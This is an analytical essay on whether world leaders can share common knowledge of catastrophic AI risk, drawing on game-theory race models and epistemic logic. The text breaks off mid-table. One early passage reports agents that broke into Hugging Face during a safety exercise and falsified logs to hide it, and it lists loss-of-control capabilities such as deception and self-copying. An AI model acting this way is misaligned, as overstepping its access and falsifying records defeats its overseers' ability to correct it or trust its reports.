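# Can World Leaders Recognise a Shared Threshold of Catastrophic Risk from Advanced AI, and Can It Become Common Knowledge?

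## What would count as a shared threshold, and as common knowledge of it

Superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built one, and researchers disagree about whether anybody will. Some researchers and campaigners believe that building one with the methods companies use today would endanger every state, including the builder's own. They often add that governments would stop racing toward superintelligence if each knew that its rivals also knew of the danger. Philosophers and game theorists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, which is a much stricter condition than being widely known.

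Campaigners have explicitly tried to create common knowledge. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about extinction, was explicitly intended to make it common knowledge how many experts and public figures took the worst risks seriously. Around 2024, ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on superintelligence, asked heads of state and ministers to commit publicly to treating superintelligent AI as an extinction threat. It described such commitments as a first step toward "global common knowledge". Since then, the two leading AI powers have begun to talk. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to regular exchanges on the technology's risks and benefits. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has mentioned uncontrollable AI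 agents as a possible topic, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

### The claim about the danger

Definitions of superintelligence vary. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that applies game theory to a moratorium, uses nearly the definition above but limits it to economically relevant work, and notes that the field has no agreed definition. ControlAI sets a much higher bar, requiring systems "more intelligent than all of humanity combined", which a system could fall well short of even if it outdid every individual expert. The White House uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind. Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). An American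 official who speaks of the risks of SI may therefore be talking about something as ordinary as a customer-service chatbot, and a joint text on SI need not concern superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

"Current methods" here means training large neural networks on data and reward. A neural network is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, often many billions. Engineers run text, images and other data through it and gradually adjust the values until its outputs fit the data. They then adjust it further so that it more often produces outputs that human raters or automatic tests score highly. The engineers choose the data and the scoring, but they do not write the finished system's goals into it, and nobody can yet reliably work out those goals from the values. A system that scored well in training may have acquired the goal its trainers intended, or another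 goal that happened to earn the same score.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Many alarming incidents fall short of it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes one from July 2026, when nearly 700 agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. OpenAI then moved to contain them. People lost control of the agents for a time but could still act to regain it. Roussel and colleagues list the capabilities that might prevent people from regaining control: deception, manipulation, coercion, and an AI system's ability to copy and improve itself without human help.

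With those terms in place, the claim at issue runs in four steps.

1. Companies using current methods may succeed in building superintelligence.
2. Nobody would have specified its goals directly, and nobody could check them reliably, so they might differ from what its makers wanted.
3. A system that outperforms people at planning, persuasion and computer work could prevent them from correcting it or switching it off.
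4. The resulting harm would reach every state, whichever of them built the system.

The last step makes the claim politically interesting. Roussel and colleagues treat an uncontrolled superintelligence as a threat to its developer and rivals alike. They contrast it with nuclear weapons, which the first state to build them can hope to aim at others. If the four steps hold, building an uncontrolled superintelligence first does not give a state a weapon it can direct at its rivals.

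A sceptic can dispute any step of this argument. Current methods may stop improving before they produce superintelligence. Researchers may learn to set and read a system's goals in time. A very capable system would still depend on power stations and chip factories that people run, which might leave them a way to stop it. Sources also differ on how likely catastrophe is. ControlAI writes that success by the companies "would be catastrophic", while Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe when a state races. The claim that catastrophe could well follow is easier to defend against a rival's scientists than the claim that it would. But it gives leaders a weaker reason not to build, since a leader who puts the chance of ruin at 15 per cent may decide that the prize is worth the risk, while one who accepts that ruin is certain has no reason to build.

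### Two meanings of "threshold"

A threshold of catastrophic risk can be a danger threshold or a decision threshold. A danger threshold is a point in AI development, such as a capability or a scale of training, beyond which catastrophe becomes likely. Each government has its own decision threshold, which is the level of expected harm from catastrophe above which it does better by pausing than by racing.

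The ice on a frozen lake can bear only a certain weight, whether or not anyone has measured it. People who want to fish in the middle of the lake can also have a decision threshold, which is the level of risk at which they would turn back. A man whose family is starving may walk out whatever he hears about the ice, because staying ashore looks just as deadly to him. He has no decision threshold, even though the ice can break. Now suppose the ice is a metre thick and could carry a lorry. A cautious father who has not drilled through it guesses that the chance of a crack is one in a hundred, finds that too high, and keeps his children off. He has acted on a real decision threshold, even though the ice would easily have held them.

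Models of the AI race differ over whether states resemble the father or the starving man. Roussel and colleagues calculate a decision threshold, which they call the "catastrophic threshold", at which the potential harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence outweighs the expected gain from racing. Above it, they argue, pausing serves a state's own interest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite result for the race to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of task. It argues that when the winner takes nearly everything, the size of the shared catastrophe does not affect whether a player waits or deploys. Players in that model can all agree on where the threshold lies and still deploy.

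Expected harm is probability multiplied by size, so two governments can both cross their decision thresholds with different estimates of each. Suppose winning the race safely is worth 1. A leader who thinks catastrophe has a one-in-ten chance and would be 100 times as bad as victory would be good faces an expected harm of 10. A leader who puts the chance at one in a hundred and the harm at 1,000 faces the same expected harm, so the two have equal reason to stop even though they disagree tenfold about how likely catastrophe is.

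A "shared threshold" could mean that each government, for its own reasons, prefers a joint pause to a race. This requires little agreement about the science, but it gives nobody a way to tell when a rival has gone too far. Alternatively, governments could agree on a red line, meaning a stated capability, use or behaviour of AI that must not occur. Inspectors could then at least look for violations.

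No one has established where the danger from advanced AI begins, and critics of red lines object that the threshold, if it exists, may be unknowable until someone crosses it. Governments could set a limit well below the level they fear is dangerous, but they would lose some of the technology's benefits, and a rival that believes the threshold is higher may suspect the limit is a trick to deny it those benefits. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. They have yet to set even this threshold, which is far more modest than one for stopping development.

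### From private knowledge to common knowledge

Suppose that two rival leaders each read, alone, the same secret briefing, which explains that an uncontrolled superintelligence would ruin them both. For each leader, the danger is private knowledge, because neither knows whether the other knows of it. An outsider who knew that both had read the briefing would call the same danger mutual knowledge, since everyone involved knows of it, whether or not they know that the others do.

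Suppose also that each leader would gladly pause if the other did, but would race if in doubt. A has read the briefing and wants to stop, but does not know whether B has read it. If B hasn't, B will keep building, so A keeps building too. B reasons the same way about A, so both continue even though they know the danger and would rather stop together.

Spying helps less than one might expect, because every new report settles one doubt but leaves another. Suppose A learns from a spy that B has read the briefing. B still doesn't know whether A has read it, so B keeps racing. A can work this out, and so has no reason to stop. Now suppose B's own spy reports that A has read it too. Each leader now knows that the other has read the briefing, but A doesn't know about the second report. As far as A can tell, B still doesn't know that A has read the briefing and will race for that reason.

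Then an official reads the briefing aloud to both leaders in one room. Neither learns anything new about AI, but A sees B listening and sees that B can see A listening, and the same is true for B. The reading is a public event, one that all parties witness while seeing that the others witness it, so it makes the contents of the briefing common knowledge. The leaders don't have to think through an endless chain of "I know that you know", because seeing each other listen removes the doubt at every level. They can now stop together, although the situation does not compel them to.

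Real diplomacy lacks several conditions assumed in the room example. There, both leaders trusted the briefing. If B suspects that A's officials wrote it to slow B down, reading it aloud makes it common knowledge that the document was read, but doesn't establish that either leader believes it. Governments also never reach the certainty the example assumes, which is why theorists have developed a weaker version of common knowledge, common p-belief, in which each level of belief holds with probability at least p.

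The example also included the assumption that each leader would pause if the other did. A leader who prefers to race whatever the other side does can hear the briefing in the same room as the rival, believe it, see that the rival believes it, and still race.

Finally, Roussel and colleagues concede that their model treats nations as single rational actors, when in practice policy results from many smaller contests, such as a ruling party's effort to survive a four-year electoral cycle. Two presidents may therefore come to know things about each other that their successors, generals and company directors do not.

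### Four tests

Asking whether leaders can recognise a shared threshold, and whether it would matter, raises four separate questions, and answering yes to one does not settle the others.

1. Is the statement of the danger true enough to defend before hostile experts?
2. Do the leaders believe it?
3. Does each leader know that the others believe it?
4. Does that knowledge change what their states do?

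ControlAI's *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* argues that the main obstacle to a ban is a lack of basic awareness, because most of the lawmakers and journalists the group reaches have never heard the problem explained plainly. This is a campaign's account of its own meetings, but it is plausible, and if it is right, the remedy would cost little. However, belief in the danger can speed up a race as well as slow it. Elon Musk's fear of advanced AI was among his reasons for helping to found OpenAI. Someone who believes a technology could end the world usually also believes it is powerful, and may conclude that he had better control it himself.

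Roussel and colleagues point out that players' decisions depend on how much harm they believe an uncontrolled superintelligence would do, not on how much it would actually do. Leaders will therefore not stop for a real danger they don't believe in, and they might all stop for an exaggerated one. Yet the researchers' model treats this harm as a single objective figure, and they leave for later work what each side believes about it and what each can find out about the other's belief. Their finding that a pause can be in a state's interest is thus relevant to the last test but not to the third, where common knowledge would matter.

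Conduct is the evidence that needs the most careful interpretation. A leader can acknowledge a danger in public without changing course. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported a November 2026 speech in which Bessent spoke of guarding against shared risks while the two countries went on competing for supremacy in AI. A government may also slow its AI programme because money runs short, voters object or an accident embarrasses it, regardless of what its rival knows. To attribute a pause to common knowledge, one would have to show that the leaders were unwilling to stop while each was unsure of the other, and that they became willing once that doubt had gone.

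## Game theory on when a state gains by pausing

Doubt about a rival can stop a leader from pausing only if the leader would pause without that doubt. Whether the leader would do so depends on what each state would gain or lose under each combination of choices. Game theorists have long studied two simple cases with opposite answers.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. Police hold two suspects in separate rooms, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Betrayal brings each suspect a lighter sentence whatever the other does, so game theorists call it the dominant choice. Both therefore betray, and both spend longer in prison than if both had stayed silent. A promise to stay silent would not help, because each would do better by breaking it even if he were certain the other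 would keep it.

In a coordination game, each side wants to match the other's choice. For example, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a rabbit alone. If one hunts the stag, the other does best to join him, but if one hunts rabbits, the other does best to hunt rabbits too, since a lone stag hunter catches nothing. Both outcomes are stable, meaning neither hunter gains by changing only his own choice, but both hunters prefer the stag. A promise to hunt the stag helps because a hunter who expects the other to keep it has no reason to break it. Writers on AI also call this game a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

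In a coordination game, knowing each other's fears might be enough for two states to pause, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would keep racing no matter how well each knew the other's fears.

### From costs to choices

Roussel and colleagues do not assume either game. They let the size of the possible catastrophe decide which one the states are in. A frontrunner and a laggard each choose once, at the same time, whether to race toward superintelligence or to pause. Winning the race safely counts as 1, and everything else is measured against that. The model has five quantities:

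- Δ is the capability gap, the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and wealth. At parity it is 0.
- W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. A state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − W, so W = 1 means that the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, which falls on both states. If C is 3, catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
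- σ is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the more often luck beats the better-equipped side.
- s is safety. A pausing state has s = 1. A racing state has s = 0.85, so if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe.

When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), and the laggard wins the rest of the time. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. If r is the rival's safety, a state's expected payoff is:

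chance of winning × [s − (1 − s)C] + chance of losing × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Each bracket weighs a safe result against a catastrophic one, and only the winner's level of safety counts. Setting the payoff from pausing equal to the payoff from racing gives the value of C at which a state switches between the two. Each state has two such values because its choice depends on whether its rival pauses or races.

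| | Pauses if the rival pauses, once C exceeds | Pauses even if the rival races, once C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner | W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1 | sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1 |
| Laggard | W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1 | sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × P − 1 |

These four thresholds define four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In Preemption, a race is the only stable outcome, because each state fears defeat more than catastrophe. In Trust, the states are in a coordination game in which a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to catch up. In Safe Harmony, both pause and neither is tempted to race.

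### Two evenly matched states

Roussel and colleagues show their thresholds as graphs, so the figures here are calculated from their formulas. If two states are at parity in a winner-takes-all race, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, and one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance of winning rises from 50 to about 82 per cent. Racing is dominant when C is below about 1.59, which puts the states in a prisoner's dilemma. Pausing is dominant when C is above about 8.86. Between those values, each state does best to copy the other.

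Suppose that C is 3. The table gives the payoff to one state, depending on what it and its rival do.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| State races | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Pausing is better than racing by 0.17 if the rival also pauses, and worse by 0.16 if the rival races. Because the possible gain and loss are almost equal, a state should pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is at least about 48 per cent. This threshold falls as the catastrophe gets worse, from about 79 per cent when C is 2 to about 13 per cent when C is 6.

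A leader's private doubts can therefore prevent a pause that both sides want. Suppose each leader puts C at 3 but thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other puts it at 1. A leader who puts C at 1 will race whatever the other does. Each therefore sees at most a 40 per cent chance that the other will pause, below the 48 per cent needed to justify pausing, so both race and get −0.03 when they could have had 0.50. If each learned that the other also puts C at 3, and that the other knew the same about him, a pause would become possible. They would not need to be certain, so common p-belief, the weaker form of common knowledge, may be enough. But if each still expected the other to race out of habit or suspicion, racing would remain the best reply.

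A leader's knowledge of his rival's beliefs matters only in this middle band. With C at 1, a leader would race even if he trusted his rival completely to pause. With C at 10, he would stop even if he were certain that his rival would race.

That last result is hard to reconcile with how states behave. Many people would say that human extinction is more than ten times as bad as winning a technology race is good. Under the model, a leader who agreed and accepted the 15 per cent risk should pause immediately, even alone. Yet Roussel and colleagues describe the present as dominated by competition. Either leaders do not believe the numbers, or the model makes a lone pause look more attractive than it is.

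### When one state is ahead

If the frontrunner has a lead of 0.2 and everything else is unchanged, it wins about 88 per cent of races in which both sides make the same choice. By the same formulas, once C is above about 1.35, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard joins the pause only once C reaches about 3.56, and would not pause while the frontrunner kept racing until C reached about 16.4. The two states therefore have different decision thresholds even though they agree exactly about the danger.

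Subversion occurs when C is between 1.35 and 3.56. At C = 2, a laggard has a 12 per cent chance of winning if it pauses alongside the frontrunner and a 38 per cent chance if it races. Racing raises its payoff from 0.12 to 0.21, even after allowing for the risk of ruin. The laggard has little to lose by racing because it expects to be beaten anyway. It will therefore race even if the frontrunner fully convinces it of the danger.

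A laggard might pause if it were promised a share of the winnings. *The IAEA Solution*, a model of technology races published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return for the leader's other discoveries. In the example above, with C still at 2, the laggard would pause if it could count on getting a little over a third of the value of winning when the leader wins without a catastrophe. Hostility matters for the same reason, because it affects how much the laggard loses if the leader wins. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model from the same centre, a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

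Above 3.56, both states pause, and they need to know less about each other than at parity. The frontrunner will pause whatever the laggard thinks. With C at 5, the laggard must be at least about 38 per cent sure that the frontrunner will pause. Knowing that the frontrunner takes the danger seriously is enough to make it that sure, so the two states don't need an endless chain of "I know that you know". The coordination game disappears once the frontrunner's chance of winning an even contest passes about 79 per cent, which happens at a gap of about 0.13, so common knowledge matters most when rivals are close.

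All this assumes that the states know who is ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing measures of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Governments are therefore likely to disagree about the balance of power. With C at 2, two states would both pause if each believed it was 0.2 ahead, and both race if each believed it was 0.2 behind.

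### What the model takes for granted

The paper is not peer-reviewed. Two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, list affiliations with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The authors' sympathies could more easily have affected the choice of assumptions than the algebra, which anyone can check with a calculator. Several of the assumptions favour the conclusion that a state gains by pausing.

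The 15 per cent risk is one of them. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, which they say are very uncertain. In the model, 1 − s is also both the chance that a racing state causes a catastrophe and the source of its extra speed. A government that thinks racing is less dangerous must therefore also think that it saves less time, though the first belief doesn't imply the second. The table shows how far the thresholds at parity move when one assumption changes, again calculated from the paper's formulas.

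| Assumptions | Racing is dominant below C = | Pausing is dominant above C = |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, risk 15% | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| σ raised to 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| W lowered to 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Risk lowered to 5% | 2.93 | 5.16 |

The specific numbers here are less robust than the finding that a decision threshold exists and falls when the loser keeps more or luck plays a larger part, so no single number should be treated as the threshold.

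A deeper problem is that a pause in the model means careful development, whereas campaigners for a moratorium mean that companies should stop. In the model, two pausing states still produce a superintelligence, which is safe, and one of them still wins. The 0.50 that each gets from a joint pause at parity is an even chance of safe supremacy. A state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, also safely. Roussel and colleagues also present σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always builds it.

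Suppose instead that a pausing state really stops, and that leaders value a world in which nobody builds superintelligence at the same 0.50. At parity, with W = 1, a state would then gain by racing against a stopped rival as long as C was below about 2.33. It would never gain by stopping while its rival raced, because the rival would be sure to win, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and joining the race would give the state an even chance of victory without changing that risk. Safe Harmony would vanish, and every value of C above 2.33 would give a coordination game. The advice to halt alone when C is 10 depended on the assumption that a "paused" state goes on competing.

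The model also assumes that any state choosing to pause does so completely, with no secret laboratory and no company that carries on. A reader can allow for cheating by lowering the estimated probability that the rival pauses. If a leader is 80 per cent sure that a rival's president means to stop, but thinks that only half of such orders get carried out, that probability is 40 per cent, which is too low for the leader's state to gain by pausing at C = 3.

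Finally, both states in the paper's model use the same C, so the example above of the two doubtful leaders goes beyond that model. Roussel and colleagues show that there is a band in which knowledge of the other side could decide the outcome, but not how leaders would get that knowledge.

### Does a lone pause make anyone safer?

Other researchers' models agree with parts of this picture. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), considers two countries that can each develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) at a baseline speed or accelerate at the expense of safety. The first country to develop AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the other has a probability x, less than a half, of being first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c.

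Accelerating alone raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is larger than the shared cost, c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. With c at 2, each country accelerates even if it trusts the other to hold back. With c at 4.8, each would hold back if it thought the other was at least 50 per cent likely to do so. That threshold, calculated from the payoffs, is always the gain divided by c.

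In the RAND model, however large c is, restraint is not worthwhile for a state whose rival accelerates. Both states suffer the loss c once either accelerates, so c does not affect the other's decision. Roussel and colleagues reach a different answer because they assume that the risk depends only on the winner's safety, so a careful state that wins prevents the catastrophe. In the RAND model, a state's care cannot prevent it once the rival has accelerated. If the RAND model is closer to the truth, states always need assurance about their rivals, even when both sides dread the outcome.

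Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives and ends it. If one country accelerates, the other can punish it by accelerating in every later round. This threat works well while AGI is probably far away and cautious development brings steady benefits. It weakens as AGI gets closer, because a country that breaks the agreement may win before the other can punish it. They conclude that, in addition to shared fear, the two countries would need ways to establish common knowledge and verify each other's commitments. Their model cannot test this conclusion, because they assume that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks from the start.

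People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence say that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act to survive. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if both premises hold, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it was finished. They add that a system able to overpower every army would also overpower the army of the state that built it if it escaped control, and that whoever controlled it at home could dispense with courts and elections. They conclude that each state would rather refrain from racing if it believed that the other would too.

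In Katzke and Futerman's example, both states get 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should refrain if it thinks its rival is at least 11 per cent likely to refrain (calculated from the published payoffs). Katzke and Futerman infer that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. But the percentage is low because they set the payoff for joint restraint at 10, a number chosen for illustration. If that payoff were only 3, each state would have to be at least 50 per cent sure that the other would refrain.

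Their argument also depends heavily on the premise that states seek security. A ruler who wants to dominate may accept a risk that one who is only afraid would refuse. The danger to courts and elections is bad for the country, but the person who would end up in control may not see it that way.

### The case for racing whatever the rival does

The argument that racing is the dominant strategy is that the winner gains so much and the loser cannot recover. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to give its owners complete dominance over everyone else. Hunter Ash, whom the 2026 forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, argues that the nuclear analogy fails because a country that suffers a nuclear attack can retaliate, but one that loses the race to superintelligence cannot build its own afterwards. He also thinks that nobody could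 enforce a treaty, and that an agreement would make sense only if the chance of doom were well above 50 per cent.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the 2025 model in which the size of a shared catastrophe does not affect the decision to deploy, supports the same conclusion, as does recent corporate behaviour. When the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition in October 2025, Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, had already announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, took Wu's plan as a sign of who would benefit if America stopped alone.

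Katzke and Futerman illustrate the argument with numbers, although they reject its conclusion. In their example, an American president believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. He also believes that if America holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which would be just as bad for America as losing control. If he cares only about national survival, he will choose to build it because that carries the lower risk.

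This is a serious argument, and it doesn't depend on the president being reckless or badly informed. But it doesn't show that racing is dominant, which would require that a leader race even if he were certain that the rival had stopped. The president's decision depends on his estimate of what China will do. If he came to think that the chance of China going ahead was 5 per cent, by the same reasoning he should stop. Ash's point about treaties also bears on that estimate, since a treaty that nobody can enforce is a reason to distrust a rival's promise.

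A leader in that position must decide whether sole possession of superintelligence is worth the risk of building it. The forum post, by a philosophy teacher, offers a simple rule. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, racing against a rival who has stopped makes sense only while the chance of doom is below 10 per cent. If doom is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1 per cent. Ash's figure of 50 per cent would be right only for someone who thought doom was only as bad as winning is good. The harm of losing doesn't affect the limit, because a rival that has stopped isn't going to win.

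In the RAND model, by contrast, the fear of losing matters a great deal because A − B is part of the test. The two models differ because countries developing AGI at baseline speed are still competing, and either may get there first. An agreement to proceed carefully therefore leaves in place the fear that drives the race. Agreeing to stop removes that fear for as long as both sides comply, but a state then has more to gain from being the only one to break the agreement.

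Some leaders could still prefer to race. A leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, perhaps because his scientists tell him they have solved the problem of control, is below most of these limits. A reader of the forum post pointed out that an ageing decision-maker might also have a more personal motive, since building superintelligence quickly might let him live more or less for ever. The author replied that government officials are not yet thinking in those terms, though the heads of AI companies may be. For such leaders, the race is indeed a prisoner's dilemma, and learning that their rivals are frightened would only encourage them to race.

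### What rivals learn about each other's progress

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the oldest of these models, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each can go faster by neglecting safety. Disaster can become more likely when there are more teams or more enmity between them. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that it can also become more likely when the teams have more information about one another.

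*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extended the model to two states and added an element of luck. Each state has some capability and can give up speed for safety. Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between them.

When luck plays no part and both states know exactly how far apart they are, the leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap between them (Δ) divided by their enmity (η), up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.9, the safety level is about 0.22, so the leader wins but disaster follows 78 per cent of the time. At the same enmity, a leader with a gap of 0.9 or more chooses complete safety. Learning about each other's progress therefore leads states to take more care if they are far apart and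 less if they are close.

Which effect is stronger depends on how reliably a small lead produces victory, which Emery-Xu and colleagues measure with a parameter, m. In the case they plot, with enmity at 0.9, open information is more dangerous than secrecy when m is above 6, and less dangerous when m is below 6. Their m plays the same role as 1/σ in the formula of Roussel and colleagues, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to an m of 10, where openness does harm, and a σ of 0.2 to an m of 5, where it helps. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways, but it suggests that nobody can say in general whether rivals should reveal their progress.

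Emery-Xu and colleagues find both effects in the Cold War. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, when the Americans were close behind. President Eisenhower then sped up a programme he had allowed to drift, and the first American satellite followed within four months. In the missile race, unverifiable Soviet boasts led the Americans to think they were far behind. By the time they learned the truth in 1961, they had built 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Both cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and both have other explanations.

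In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a disaster wipes out the benefits of winning but is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Their payoff is the formula of Roussel and colleagues with C set to 0. A state that fears defeat as much as extinction has no reason to risk one to avoid the other, so nobody in this model would agree to a moratorium on the grounds that catastrophe is worse than defeat. Much of the difference between the pessimistic and hopeful models comes from this assumption about what leaders value, which cannot be settled mathematically.

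Emery-Xu and colleagues also ask what happens when states learn how advanced their rivals are, whereas common knowledge of the danger would require states to learn how frightened their rivals are. A government could in principle reveal its fears and keep its progress secret. But its rival would then want proof that it had stopped, and inspectors checking its laboratories would probably find out how far it had got.

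Katzke and Futerman approach this problem through the work of the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because it is hard to let inspectors see enough to prove compliance without letting them see enough to threaten a state's security. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is an easier case than most, because building it would require enormous data centres that rivals can already see from above and that governments could keep separate from military computers. They concede that this would change if developers learned to spread training over many smaller sites or to build superintelligence with much less computing power.

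## The theory of how a belief becomes common knowledge

Two evenly matched leaders who fear the same catastrophe may both want to pause and still race, because neither is confident enough that the other will stop. Whether they can solve this by telling each other they want to pause depends on how they communicate. In some models, even a long and careful exchange of assurances leaves both sides no better off than silence would.

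### Two generals and their messengers

Two armies camp on opposite sides of a city. Together they can take it, but the defenders would destroy either army if it attacked alone. The generals can communicate only by sending messengers across enemy ground, and the enemy may catch any messenger.

The northern general sends a message proposing to attack at dawn. He can't tell whether it has arrived, so he waits for an answer. If it arrives, the southern general knows the plan, but he also knows that his colleague is waiting, so he sends a confirmation. If that gets through, the northern general knows that his plan arrived, but the southern general doesn't know that the confirmation did. For all he knows, his colleague is still waiting and will stay in camp. A third message would settle that doubt, but the northern general wouldn't know whether it had arrived.

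A better system of messages would not help. Suppose some set of rules guaranteed that the generals either attacked together or both stayed put. Of all the exchanges that end in an attack, take one with the fewest delivered messages, and consider the last message to arrive. Its sender can't tell whether it arrived, so he would attack even if the enemy had caught the messenger. Under the rules, neither general attacks alone, so the other would also attack without having received it. That exchange would end in an attack with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the choice of the shortest. The contradiction is avoided only if the generals attack without exchanging any messages, and they can't do that because they start without a plan.

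Halpern and Moses (1990) proved in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that generals who follow reliable rules attack only when the attack is common knowledge between them. They also proved that when delivery is uncertain, messages can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have been common knowledge without them, as *Common Knowledge Revisited* explains. According to *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, no matter how many messengers get through, it never becomes common knowledge that even one did.

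These proofs assume that the generals will accept no risk of attacking alone. But most commanders would attack after sending 100 messengers, each with an even chance of getting through, because the chance that the enemy would catch them all is less than one in a billion billion billion.

### Lewis and Aumann define it

In *Convention* (1969), a study of how people settle on shared practices such as driving on one side of the road, the philosopher David Lewis set out a few simple conditions that imply the whole endless chain of "I know that you know". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) reconstructs his account, there must be some public fact for which these hold:

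1. Everyone involved knows the public fact.
2. Anyone who knows it can infer that everyone else involved knows it too.
3. Anyone who knows it can infer the conclusion in question.
4. Everyone knows that the others draw the same inferences from it.

In the earlier example of the briefing read aloud, the public fact is that both leaders are present and listening. A knows this and infers what the briefing says. A also infers that B knows they are both listening. Since B reasons as A does, B must have inferred what the briefing says and be drawing the same conclusion about A.

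The fourth condition is the hardest for rival governments to meet. If A's officials take a laboratory's warning as evidence of danger and B's take it as evidence that the laboratory wants a subsidy, both sides can have the same document and still not share a belief. Lewis's conditions also don't guarantee that a common belief is true, so two governments could commonly believe in a danger that doesn't exist. Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge" for this reason.

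The mathematician Robert Aumann found a definition of common knowledge that can be tested on paper. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) uses an example with four possible worlds, which can be retold with two leaders. All four are equally likely, and world 1 is the real one. Each leader's scientists can narrow down the possibilities but can't identify the real world.

| World | Does superintelligence end in catastrophe? | What A can tell | What B can tell |
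|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (real) | Yes | It is 1 or 2 | It is 1, 2 or 3 |
| 2 | No | It is 1 or 2 | It is 1, 2 or 3 |
| 3 | No | It is 3 or 4 | It is 1, 2 or 3 |
| 4 | Yes | It is 3 or 4 | It is 4 |

To find out what is common knowledge, we start with the real world and add every world that A can't tell apart from it. We then add every world that B can't tell apart from any of those, and keep alternating until there are none left to add. A fact is common knowledge if it is true in every world in the final set. Here, we add world 2 for A, world 3 for B, and then world 4 for A, because A could not rule it out in world 3.

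Both leaders know that they are not in world 4. But this isn't common knowledge, because B thinks they might be in world 3, where A could not rule out world 4.

### The electronic mail game

The generals needed certainty, which real leaders never have. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that two players who are willing to gamble can face the same problem. The numbers below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of two friends choosing a restaurant, applied here to a choice between pausing and racing.

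| | Danger is real (49% likely) | Danger is not real (51% likely) |
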